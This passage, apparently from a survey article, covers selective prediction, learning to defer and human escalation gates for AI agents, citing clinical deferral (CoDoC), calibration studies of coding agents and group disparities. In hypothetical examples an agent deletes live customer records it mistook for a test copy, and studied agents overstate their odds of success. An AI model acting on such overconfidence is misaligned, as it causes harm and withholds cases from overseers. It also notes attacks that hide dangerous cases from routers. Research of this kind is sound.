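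When certificates are rare, a large share of them can be wrong even if the guarantee holds. Dong and Shinnou's theorem limits how often the procedure returns a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target, counting all attempts, including those that return nothing. Vicuna-13B passed in only 14 of the 100 splits, and in those its average error rate on fresh questions was 5.5%, above the 5% target. If δ were 0.05, five bad certificates in 100 attempts would be within the limit, but they would be more than a third of the 14 issued. Repeating the procedure until it passes is therefore a bad idea.

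Finally, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that a system can meet its error limit by accepting few cases and still not be very useful when abstentions count against it. The paper therefore certifies the acceptance rate and overall usefulness along with the error rate.

### Costs that vary, costs nobody knows and very large losses

So far every error has cost the same, which is rarely true of an agent's actions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the case. The cost of an error can vary in the same way, which gives each action its own threshold. Suppose that a wrong edit costs the coding agent's developer as much as five reviews, a wrong package 50, and the loss of the customer records 100,000. With a perfect reviewer, the confidence thresholds are 0.80, 0.98 and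 0.99999. The agent makes the edit at 97% confidence, but asks about the package at 80% and the database at 96%. The formula now accounts for consequences, which earlier required a separate rule.

Ranking the actions by expected loss also changes their order of priority. The expected losses are 0.15 for the edit, 10 for the package and 4,000 for the deletion, so the developer should see the deletion first, even though the agent is much less sure about the package. A risk–coverage curve that counts all mistakes equally would put the package ahead of the deletion.

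But the value of w has to come from somewhere other than the agent, such as a list of production systems that the agent can't edit. The agent in the example mistook the database for a test copy, which would be worth almost nothing. That mistake raises p and lowers w, so an agent that estimates w itself would set a low threshold and delete the records.

Often nobody knows w, or even c. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting the costs for disengaging a car's autopilot. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different units, and Ruggieri and Pugnana say the cost of abstaining depends heavily on context. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) treats missing cost information as normal.

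It often helps to turn the question around and ask how costly an error must be before a review pays for itself:

$$w > \frac{c}{r\,(1-p)}$$

For the deletion at 96% confidence, escalation breaks even when an error costs as much as 25 reviews with a perfect reviewer, or about 184 with the 13.6% reviewer. At $2 a review, that is $50 or about $370. The customer records are clearly worth more than either amount, so they don't need a precise valuation. The method is less useful when the plausible costs of an error fall on both sides of the break-even point. If an error might cost anything from 20 to 200 reviews, the threshold lies between 0.95 and 0.995. An agent whose confidence is usually about 97% will escalate almost nothing at 0.95 and almost everything at 0.995.

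Rare catastrophes are harder to account for because they can make up most of the average loss without appearing in the data. If one action in a hundred causes a loss of 50 and one in a million causes a loss of 10 million, ordinary errors add 0.5 to the average loss per action and catastrophes add 10. A test on 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophe, so the measured average will probably be near 0.5, when the true average is 10.5.

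More testing lowers the bound on the error rate only slowly. When a test finds no errors in m accepted cases, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound b on the true error rate solves (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. Showing with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that catastrophes occur in fewer than one in 100,000 accepted actions therefore takes about 300,000 accepted actions without a catastrophe. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million, and even one in a million is too frequent to ignore in this example.

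Chow's rule also minimises the average loss, but a company that would not survive a single large loss can't make it up on later actions, so it has good reason to pay for reviews well past the break-even point. Requiring no errors at all is usually not an alternative. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, even with simple linear classifiers, a system held to that requirement must reject every case for some data, which amounts to requiring human approval for every case.

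## Learning to defer: comparing the model with the person

Chow's rule escalates a case when the model's confidence is too low, and it assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example where this assumption causes harm. A model that screens for melanoma is poor at recognising the kind without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, escalation takes up the doctor's time and makes the diagnosis less accurate. Learning to defer, the paper's alternative, also accounts for the doctor's accuracy on each kind of case.

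### The system loss and the optimal rule

Madras and colleagues measure the errors of the whole system, whoever makes the decision. The total loss, over the cases the model keeps and those it passes to the person, is

$$L=\sum_{\text{kept}} A_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{deferred}} \big(B_i+\gamma\big)$$

Here A is the penalty for the model's answer on case i, B is the penalty for the person's answer, and γ is the added penalty for asking the person. Selective prediction is the special case in which the person's expected penalty is the same on every case. The expected value of B and γ then add up to a fixed penalty for each deferral, as in the problem Chow solved.

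Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best policy is when all errors count the same. Let p(x) be the model's chance of being right on case x, and q(x) the expert's. If asking is free, the system should defer whenever q(x) is at least p(x). With an error cost of w and a review cost of c, letting the model decide costs (1 − p)w on average and deferring costs (1 − q)w + c, so the system should defer when

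$$q(x)-\frac{c}{w} \;>\; p(x)$$

For an expert who is always right, q is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's threshold of 1 − c/w.

Suppose again that an error costs 50 and a review costs 1, and that doctors at a skin clinic are right 92% of the time on average. A designer who knows only that average would set the confidence threshold at 90%. The optimal rule leads to a different decision from that threshold in each of these four invented cases. Expected losses are in brackets.

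| Lesion | Model right | Doctor right | Threshold of 90% | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | Doctor decides (21) | Model decides (15) |
| Blurred photograph | 55% | 56% | Doctor decides (23) | Model decides (22.5) |
| Faint pattern that doctors tend to overlook | 88% | 70% | Doctor decides (16) | Model decides (6) |
| Ordinary-looking mole with a worrying history | 94% | 99% | Model decides (3) | Doctor decides (1.5) |

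The threshold uses three reviews and has a total expected loss of 63, while the optimal rule uses one review and has a loss of 45. In the last case the doctor does better because the patient's notes show that the mole has grown. The system can't read the notes, but it can learn from past cases that doctors do well on moles like this one.

A weakness of the rule is that it picks the better of two decision-makers even when both are bad. With the blurred photograph, the model makes a diagnosis that is little better than a coin toss, because the doctor would hardly improve on it. If a third option exists, such as taking another photograph, the designer has to add it with its own cost.

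Counting all errors equally can also give absurd results for an agent's actions. A reviewer at an approval gate judges a proposal, so the reviewer's chance of being right depends on the agent's:

$$q = p\,(1-f)+(1-p)\,r$$

Here r and f are again the shares of wrong and right actions that the reviewer rejects. With the values from Yan's experiment, a reviewer would be right about the database deletion only 92.7% of the time. The agent's confidence is 96%, so the rule would let it delete the records. This happens because the rule gives a needless refusal the same weight as losing the customer data. If losing the data costs 100,000, a needless refusal 10 and a review 1, acting has an expected cost of 4,000 and asking has one of about 1,618. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows such unequal costs, but most experiments in this field report plain accuracy.

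### Training the model and the router

A system has to learn p(x) and q(x) from past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. The simplest method trains one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model learns nothing about the expert, so it may use its limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway.

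They tested this on simulated data containing two groups of cases, one of which the expert handled well. They compared training the model and the router together with training them separately, and both methods could draw only straight boundaries between classes. Over 200 trials, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The advantage appeared only when the training ignored the model's errors on cases the expert got right; otherwise the two methods tied. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy with 2,000 training images, against 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set, the average advantage was about one point. Joint training therefore seems to help most when data or model capacity is limited.

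Joint training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because neural networks learn in small steps that follow the slope of the loss. A small change to the network usually changes no decision, so the error count stays flat, then jumps when a decision flips. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI, Meet Human* that such a loss is neither continuous nor differentiable, which makes it intractable for many kinds of model. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

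Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer, written ⊥. For a task with K answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a function called softmax turns them into positive shares π that add up to 1. If the right answer is y and the expert's answer is m, the loss on one case is

$$-\log \pi_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log \pi_\perp$$

The first term falls as the network puts more weight on the right answer. The second applies only when the expert was right, and falls as the network puts more weight on deferring. At the minimum, the shares are

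$$\pi_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+q(x)},\qquad \pi_\perp=\frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}$$

Suppose three diagnoses have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The shares are then 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the diagnoses and 0.44 for deferring. The system chooses the option with the largest share, so it defers, as the optimal rule requires.

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it gives the optimal rule when the model is flexible enough. The loss of Madras and colleagues was not consistent when Mozannar and Sontag extended it to several classes, and a model trained with it on CIFAR-10 learned never to defer. The guarantee is weaker for less flexible models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimizing Mozannar and Sontag's loss, or several later ones, can miss a perfect combination of model and router even when one is available.

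Mozannar and Sontag's method can also make the right choice while giving a poor estimate of the expert's reliability. Solving the last formula for q gives π⊥ / (1 − π⊥), which exceeds 100% whenever the share for deferring is above one half. The optimal share never exceeds one half, but softmax doesn't enforce that limit. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was 75% accurate on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimate of the expert's reliability exceeded 100% for 39.4% of test images.

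Their one-vs-all method replaces the competing shares with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each answer and one for whether the expert will be right, so each estimate stays between 0 and 1. In the same simulation, the average gap between estimated and actual expert accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the softmax method after capping its estimates at 100%. Overall accuracy was as good or better. Calibration matters because the optimal rule subtracts a cost from q, and an organisation that wants to change that cost later without retraining needs an accurate estimate of q.

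Joint training also has a practical drawback. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, warn that a model trained to leave some cases to people becomes useless on those cases, so it can't advise the person who receives them or take over if that person is away. Two-stage methods avoid this by training the model in the usual way and adding a router afterwards. They also suit organisations that buy a finished model and can't retrain it. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, trace the two-stage approach to work by Mao and colleagues in 2023.

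### Several experts, and asking for information

With several experts, the system compares the model's chance of being right with each expert's chance minus that expert's cost, and picks the option with the highest value. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) gave the first consistent surrogate losses for this problem. *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) extends the method so that the system consults several experts on the same case.

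Bary and colleagues route cases among several experts without training a router. Their method uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If the set has one answer, the system accepts it. If the set is "cat or dog", the system sends the case to the person who has been best at telling cats from dogs, regardless of their record on other categories.

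The researchers tested combining a model with people on CIFAR10-H, in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 of the CIFAR-10 test images. The models alone were 92–94% accurate and the average person 95%. The combination reached 99.57% at best, and its largest gain over both the model and the best available expert was 0.62 percentage points. It also spread the work, since each person consulted answered up to 11 times fewer questions than under a system that always used the most accurate people. These are best-case figures, because the researchers reported the most accurate setting and assumed detailed knowledge of each person's past mistakes.

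Sometimes no rule for choosing between the model and the expert works well, because each has information the other lacks. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove this with a small example in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. Each case has two binary features, and the four combinations correspond to four different answers. The model receives only the first feature, perhaps a summary of vital signs, and the expert receives only the second, perhaps what the patient said. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities but must then guess. Any rule for choosing between them is therefore right half the time, whereas a model that receives both features is always right.

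Their method, learning to ask, therefore trains a second model that also takes the expert's input, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a note. If the expert has time for a share β of cases, the best policy asks about the cases where this input is expected to reduce the loss most. This could help with the blurred photograph if the doctor knows something the picture doesn't show. But the model still makes the final decision, so by the definitions used earlier this is asking for advice, not escalation.

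The router can also be wrong. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the routing decision, so the router can return a set of options instead of a yes or no. The paper reports safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection. An organisation replacing an approval gate could send a case to a person whenever the router can't rule out deferral. That would preserve more of the gate's protection but require more reviews.

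### CoDoC: a test on real clinical decisions

The most detailed test on real experts' decisions is in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). Their system, CoDoC, is a router for diagnostic models that hospitals can't modify. It works without the image, but for each past case it needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, usually from a biopsy.

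CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the model and the clinician are each right at each confidence score, for patients with and without disease. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because a few unusual cases could otherwise determine where it defers. The designer chooses how to weigh sensitivity, the share of diseased patients detected, against specificity, the share of healthy patients cleared. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better under that weighting. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, show that these are typically the middle scores.

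The largest test used British breast screening, where two people read every mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. This is close to a fixed gate with two reviewers. The researchers fitted and selected the router on 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers, and tested it on 25,856 other women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
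|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it found slightly more cancers than double reading of every case, produced fewer false positives and required a third as many readings. This is good evidence that escalation can preserve the protection a human approval gate provides. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in its results table imply about 20%.

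Deferring to a single reader saves much more work, but it would have found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading. The paper still calls this version more accurate than double reading. Its statistical tests allowed sensitivity or specificity to fall by up to five points before counting a result as worse. Another setting, again with deferral to double reading, raised sensitivity to 71.0% and lowered specificity to 95.1%. It would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading and recalled about 250 more healthy women.

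On a New York dataset, with a different model, CoDoC matched a single reader's sensitivity, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so it provides little evidence about rare misses. CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it hadn't trained on, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the habits of particular people.

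CoDoC did less well in tuberculosis screening. The researchers tested it on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using five commercial models that all did better than the radiologists. CoDoC improved specificity for three of the models by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but it didn't help the two strongest. Even when the researchers trained the router on the test data itself and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, it could barely improve on those two models. A router that sees the image might still find cases where the radiologist does better. But as models improve, comparing accuracy will probably give fewer reasons to involve a person.

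CoDoC's results come from stored records. The clinicians had read the images during ordinary work, and the researchers later calculated what would have happened if the system had consulted them on only some of the images. People may judge differently when they see only the hard cases. *Nature Medicine* published the study in July 2023, and the team released the code. Dvijotham and Cemgil wrote at the time that they were working with outside partners to evaluate the system, and stressed that the research had not taken place in a real clinic. The later work discussed here extends the methods but also relies on datasets rather than clinics.

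### Objections and replies

Most experiments in this field simulate the expert. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data, and Verma and Nalisnick's skin-lesion "expert" was another neural network with access to the patient's age and similar details. Simulated experts are often perfect on some classes and guess on the rest, a pattern that a router learns easily. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* also used synthetic experts, whose cost and specialisation could be controlled. It describes fixed expert behaviour and answers collected in advance as typical constraints of the field. CoDoC and the work of Bary and colleagues are therefore better evidence than the gains measured in simulations.

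Average accuracy can also hide harm to one group. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator of offensive posts who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The gap between the two groups in the share of harmless tweets flagged as offensive was 3 percentage points for the moderator alone, 23 for the model alone, and 45 when the system deferred to whichever was more confident. Adding the moderator widened the model's gap because the moderator saw only the tweets that the system passed on.

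Experts also change. They gain experience, get tired and leave, and a router trained on their old decisions may then send cases to the wrong person. Bary and colleagues' method lets an organisation add a person without retraining, by recording that person's answers on some labelled cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that switches between deferral policies according to how uncertain it is about unfamiliar conditions. In tests on fraud detection, it beat existing methods, including when human decisions were scarce and reviewers had limited capacity. Research on the problem continues in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

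A router also gives an attacker a new target. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) develops both attacks on deferral systems and defences against them. An attacker who makes a dangerous case look like one the model handles well may keep it from reaching the reviewer. A fixed gate has no routing decision to manipulate, although an attacker can still try to deceive the reviewer.

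The most serious practical objection, raised by Leitão and colleagues, is that learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case, whereas fraud analysts may see only the hardest 5% of purchases. Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting the missing human decisions from the available ones. They tested this on CIFAR10-H, with human labels for about 5,000 images and none for the other 50,000. Accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the confidence method, but the share of images the model classified itself fell from 79% to 52%. Each additional error avoided took about 23 more human decisions, so the change is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than 23 reviews.

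In that experiment, the researchers chose at random which images had human labels. Leitão and colleagues argue that the approach fails when an earlier system has sent people only the difficult cases, because how well people do on those cases is a poor guide to how they would do on the rest. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) needs only a few examples from each expert, but it assumes that an expert treats similar cases consistently. The right answer may be missing even when there are plenty of human decisions. For example, nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, or whether a command that a developer rejected would have done damage.

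An organisation that already runs a fixed gate is better placed than most to train a router, because it has a record of a human decision on every action. Someone would first have to establish which of those decisions were right. Once the router replaces the gate, people stop deciding the cases it keeps, so the organisation can no longer measure how well they would have done on them. It could keep measuring this by sending people a random sample of all actions, though that would include some reviews that the optimal rule would skip.

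## How miscalibration undermines escalation

Chow's rule and learning to defer both depend on p, the system's estimate of how likely its action is to be right. This estimate can be poorly calibrated, so that actions given a 98% chance of being right are right only 88% of the time. The system can also be poor at discrimination, the ability to give right decisions higher confidence than wrong ones, so that harmful actions get as much confidence as good ones. A designer can often make up for poor calibration by moving the threshold, but this does little for poor discrimination.

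### The cost of a biased estimate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju showed that overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the amount of the bias. With the earlier losses of 50 for an error and 1 for a perfect review, the correct threshold is 0.98. An agent that overstates every probability by 0.10 then acts without review whenever its true probability of being right is at least 0.88. When that probability is 0.90, the agent accepts an expected loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1 from review.

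If actions fall evenly between 0.88 and 0.98, the average loss from acting on them is 3.5, which is 2.5 more than from reviewing them. An agent that understates every probability by 0.10 escalates everything. This wastes reviews only on actions above 0.98, and each wasted review adds a loss of at most 1. When errors cause large losses, overconfidence therefore does more damage per affected action, though a routine workload may contain many more actions above 0.98 than below it.

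If an agent overstates its confidence by a consistent amount, a designer can subtract the bias, or set the escalation threshold on held-out cases without knowing the bias. But reported confidence can't exceed 100%, so an overconfident agent can report 100% both for an action that is 90% likely to be right and for one that is 99.9% likely. Correcting the scores later can't separate the two actions, so a large enough bias also prevents the system from ranking them by how likely they are to be right.

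Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For calibration, they often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort decisions into bands by stated confidence, measure the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of decisions that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of decisions.

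The AUROC can hide the errors that matter most for escalation. In the earlier table of ten ranked cases, it is 0.81 because the right case ranks above the wrong one in 17 of the 21 pairs that contain one of each. Swapping the outcomes of the first and fifth cases puts an error at the top and lowers the AUROC to 0.62. That is still better than chance, even though the same swap makes the area under the risk–coverage curve worse than a random order would give.

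### Coding agents that forecast their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own failures. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change about four files on average. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the code but not run or change it. After the work, it could also read the finished patch, but it had no test results. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

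| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

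Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A team that merged patches without review whenever the estimate was at least 70% would have merged most of the failures.

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before doing the work than after it, even though they had more information afterward. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the agent more confident. On a task in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the right setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed. With 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.12 or more, so chance could explain the difference for any one model.

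Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so they were barely better at separating failures from successes. Claude's fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These larger drops on failures would help a reviewer choose which patches to read, if they hold up in a larger sample. Searching for bugs also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

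The researchers then rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to actual success. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the tasks.

A score like this is calibrated but nearly useless for routing. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 puts almost all the rescaled estimates between about 23% and 50%. A threshold above 50% then escalates nearly everything, and one below 23% escalates nearly nothing. With a perfect reviewer, Chow's threshold is above 50% whenever the loss from an error is more than twice the loss from a review, so in most real settings the recalibrated agent would send nearly every patch to a human, as the fixed gate does. This saves almost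 no work, though it is much safer than accepting patches based on a false estimate of 73%.

### Confidence during long tasks

Escalating partway through a task would save more than escalating at the end, if the agent could detect that it was going wrong. Kaddour and colleagues also collected confidence estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agents' steps. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. But the estimates for successful and failed tasks stayed within five percentage points, so a rule that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful tasks as well as failing ones.

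*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in long web searches. Halfway through, agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. For all three ways of asking for confidence, the answers predicted failure poorly early on and sharply better near the end. By then, an agent that changes things in the world may already have done damage.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that good confidence estimates for each step don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task, states 98% confidence in each, and is right on 98% of them. If its errors are independent, it completes 67% of tasks without one. If the errors all fall in the same few tasks, it completes up to 98%, and if no task has more than one, it completes only 60%. Real errors tend to be connected, because each step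 builds on the last. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

### Overconfidence that varies from task to task

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran their threshold experiments without the accuracy figure, to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. The tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests cancelled, lenders approved loans, or readers rated Wikipedia comments as toxic. If a model escalated as often without the figure as it had when given a figure of 85%, the researchers took 85% as its estimate.

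By this measure, the eight models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method infers belief from behaviour, so a model that escalates for some other reason will look less confident than it is.

An average can also conceal large errors that cancel out. GPT-5-mini's average belief was 80% and its accuracy 78%, but its belief was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. Subtracting the average bias of two points would correct neither. Confidence also did not predict caution. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest belief in its own accuracy, at 97%, yet its implicit threshold was above 100%, while GPT-5-mini's was 53%. An organisation has to measure both a model's confidence and its threshold on the organisation's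 own tasks.

Cost information and reasoning helped mainly in combination. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62.0% of cases at baseline, 63.9% with the costs stated, 61.9% with room to reason and 78.8% with both. Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the near-perfect result after fine-tuning fell to about 84% across all cost ratios. Even that overstates the model's ability, because when an error costs as much as 20 or 50 reviews, the accuracy threshold for skipping review is 95% or 98%, so an invented accuracy of 80% still leads to the correct choice.

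### Results on newer models

Models released since mid-2026 often discriminate better, at least when answering questions. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test with questions about changes in satellite images, most of the recent models had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost level, at 0.79 and 0.78, but Astra reported high confidence far more often. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted 45.4% of Astra's answers, of which 98.9% were right. It would have accepted only 1.9% of Opus 5.5's answers, although even its answers with confidence below 0.7 were right 79% of the time. On questions like these, a company that switched from Astra to Opus 5.5 and kept its threshold would have to review 98.1% of answers instead of 54.6%, even though the two models rank their answers almost equally well.

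The direction of the bias also differs between models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models guess who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27.0% of the time with an average confidence of 17.5%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%. Fable named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, Gemini 4 Carbon in 3.1% and DeepSeek in 5.1%.

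A model's confidence can also be reliable in one field and unreliable in another. GPT-6 Sol was right on 96.4% of the satellite questions it answered with a confidence of at least 0.9. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the same model was overconfident by 8 to 16 points on medical benchmarks, and only 41.1% of the answers it gave with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were right.

A model's confidence estimates can sometimes be badly calibrated but still rank problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were well posed and still open, its estimated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. The AUROC was 0.71, though with nine successes this is uncertain by about 0.2.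 The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

This ranking would help a mathematician decide where to use computing time, but it would not justify letting the model act alone, because the model failed on six of the nine problems it rated at 80% or more. Selective escalation needs a group of top-ranked cases that the model gets nearly all right, and a weak system may not have one.

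### Why confident errors escape

Any error above the threshold is a miss, however good the reviewer. If the system makes E₁ errors above the threshold and E₂ below it, and the reviewer stops a share r of those that arrive, then

$$\text{misses under escalation}=E_1+(1-r)\,E_2,\qquad \text{misses at a gate}=(1-r)(E_1+E_2)$$

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers, so escalating answers below 90% would have caught none of its 21 errors. Claude Fable 5 gave less than 90% for 26 of its 123 answers, and the same rule would have caught eight of its 13 errors. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers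 because of their format, so the real error counts are probably lower.

With Fable 5, five of the 13 errors escape escalation even if the reviewer is perfect. Counting only errors, a fixed gate does better once its reviewer catches more than eight of the 13, or 62%. People asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment stopped 59.6% of the overreach, and Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Escalation can therefore compete with most of the gates measured so far when a model ranks its answers as well as Fable 5 does. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the same questions, a fixed gate is better if its reviewer catches any errors at all.

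*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that escalate, calls confidently wrong predictions the central failure of such systems. It argues that no threshold on a miscalibrated signal can recover the missed escalations. This is true when the signal does not distinguish errors from correct predictions, but not when the bias is uniform, because a different threshold corrects that.

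Such errors are common because one mistake often produces both the wrong action and the confidence in it, as when the coding agent mistook the live database for a test copy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* gives a medical example, in which models meant to detect fluid around the lung can learn to look for a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They do badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients who haven't been diagnosed.

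### Unequal effects on groups

Shortcuts like this make selective prediction treat groups differently. The paper on disparities tested this effect on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the model abstained more. On one dataset, where the model identifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell because the model's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong. On a language task, lowering average coverage to 50% raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

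Training the model to be equally accurate across groups before it abstains largely fixed this, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires each example to be labeled by group. For an agent, one such group might be customers whose servers follow unusual naming conventions, and nobody may have thought to label them.

Groups can also differ in how often the system escalates their cases. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a single confidence threshold escalates every group at the same rate, whatever the threshold's value, only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so their cases wait for a person more often. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts students' answers abstained at similar rates for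 each gender (19–22%), but more often for older pupils (22–29%) than for younger ones (15–18%). The paper does not count the age difference as unfair, because it reflects how hard the cases were. Whether escalation is a burden depends on what follows it, since a person's attention may be worth the delay.

Separate thresholds address the unequal error rates directly, but models then answer fewer questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for each topic and difficulty level. On one benchmark, two small models then stayed within a 10% error limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly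 exceeded the limit.

### When conditions change

The same study shows how a threshold can fail when only the mix of cases changes. With a single threshold, a moderate shift in the mix pushed the error rate above the limit in up to 47% of trials. Suppose a system errs on 5% of the easy cases it accepts and 25% of the hard ones. If four in five accepted cases are easy, the error rate is 9%. If half are easy, it is 15%, although the system handles each case as before.

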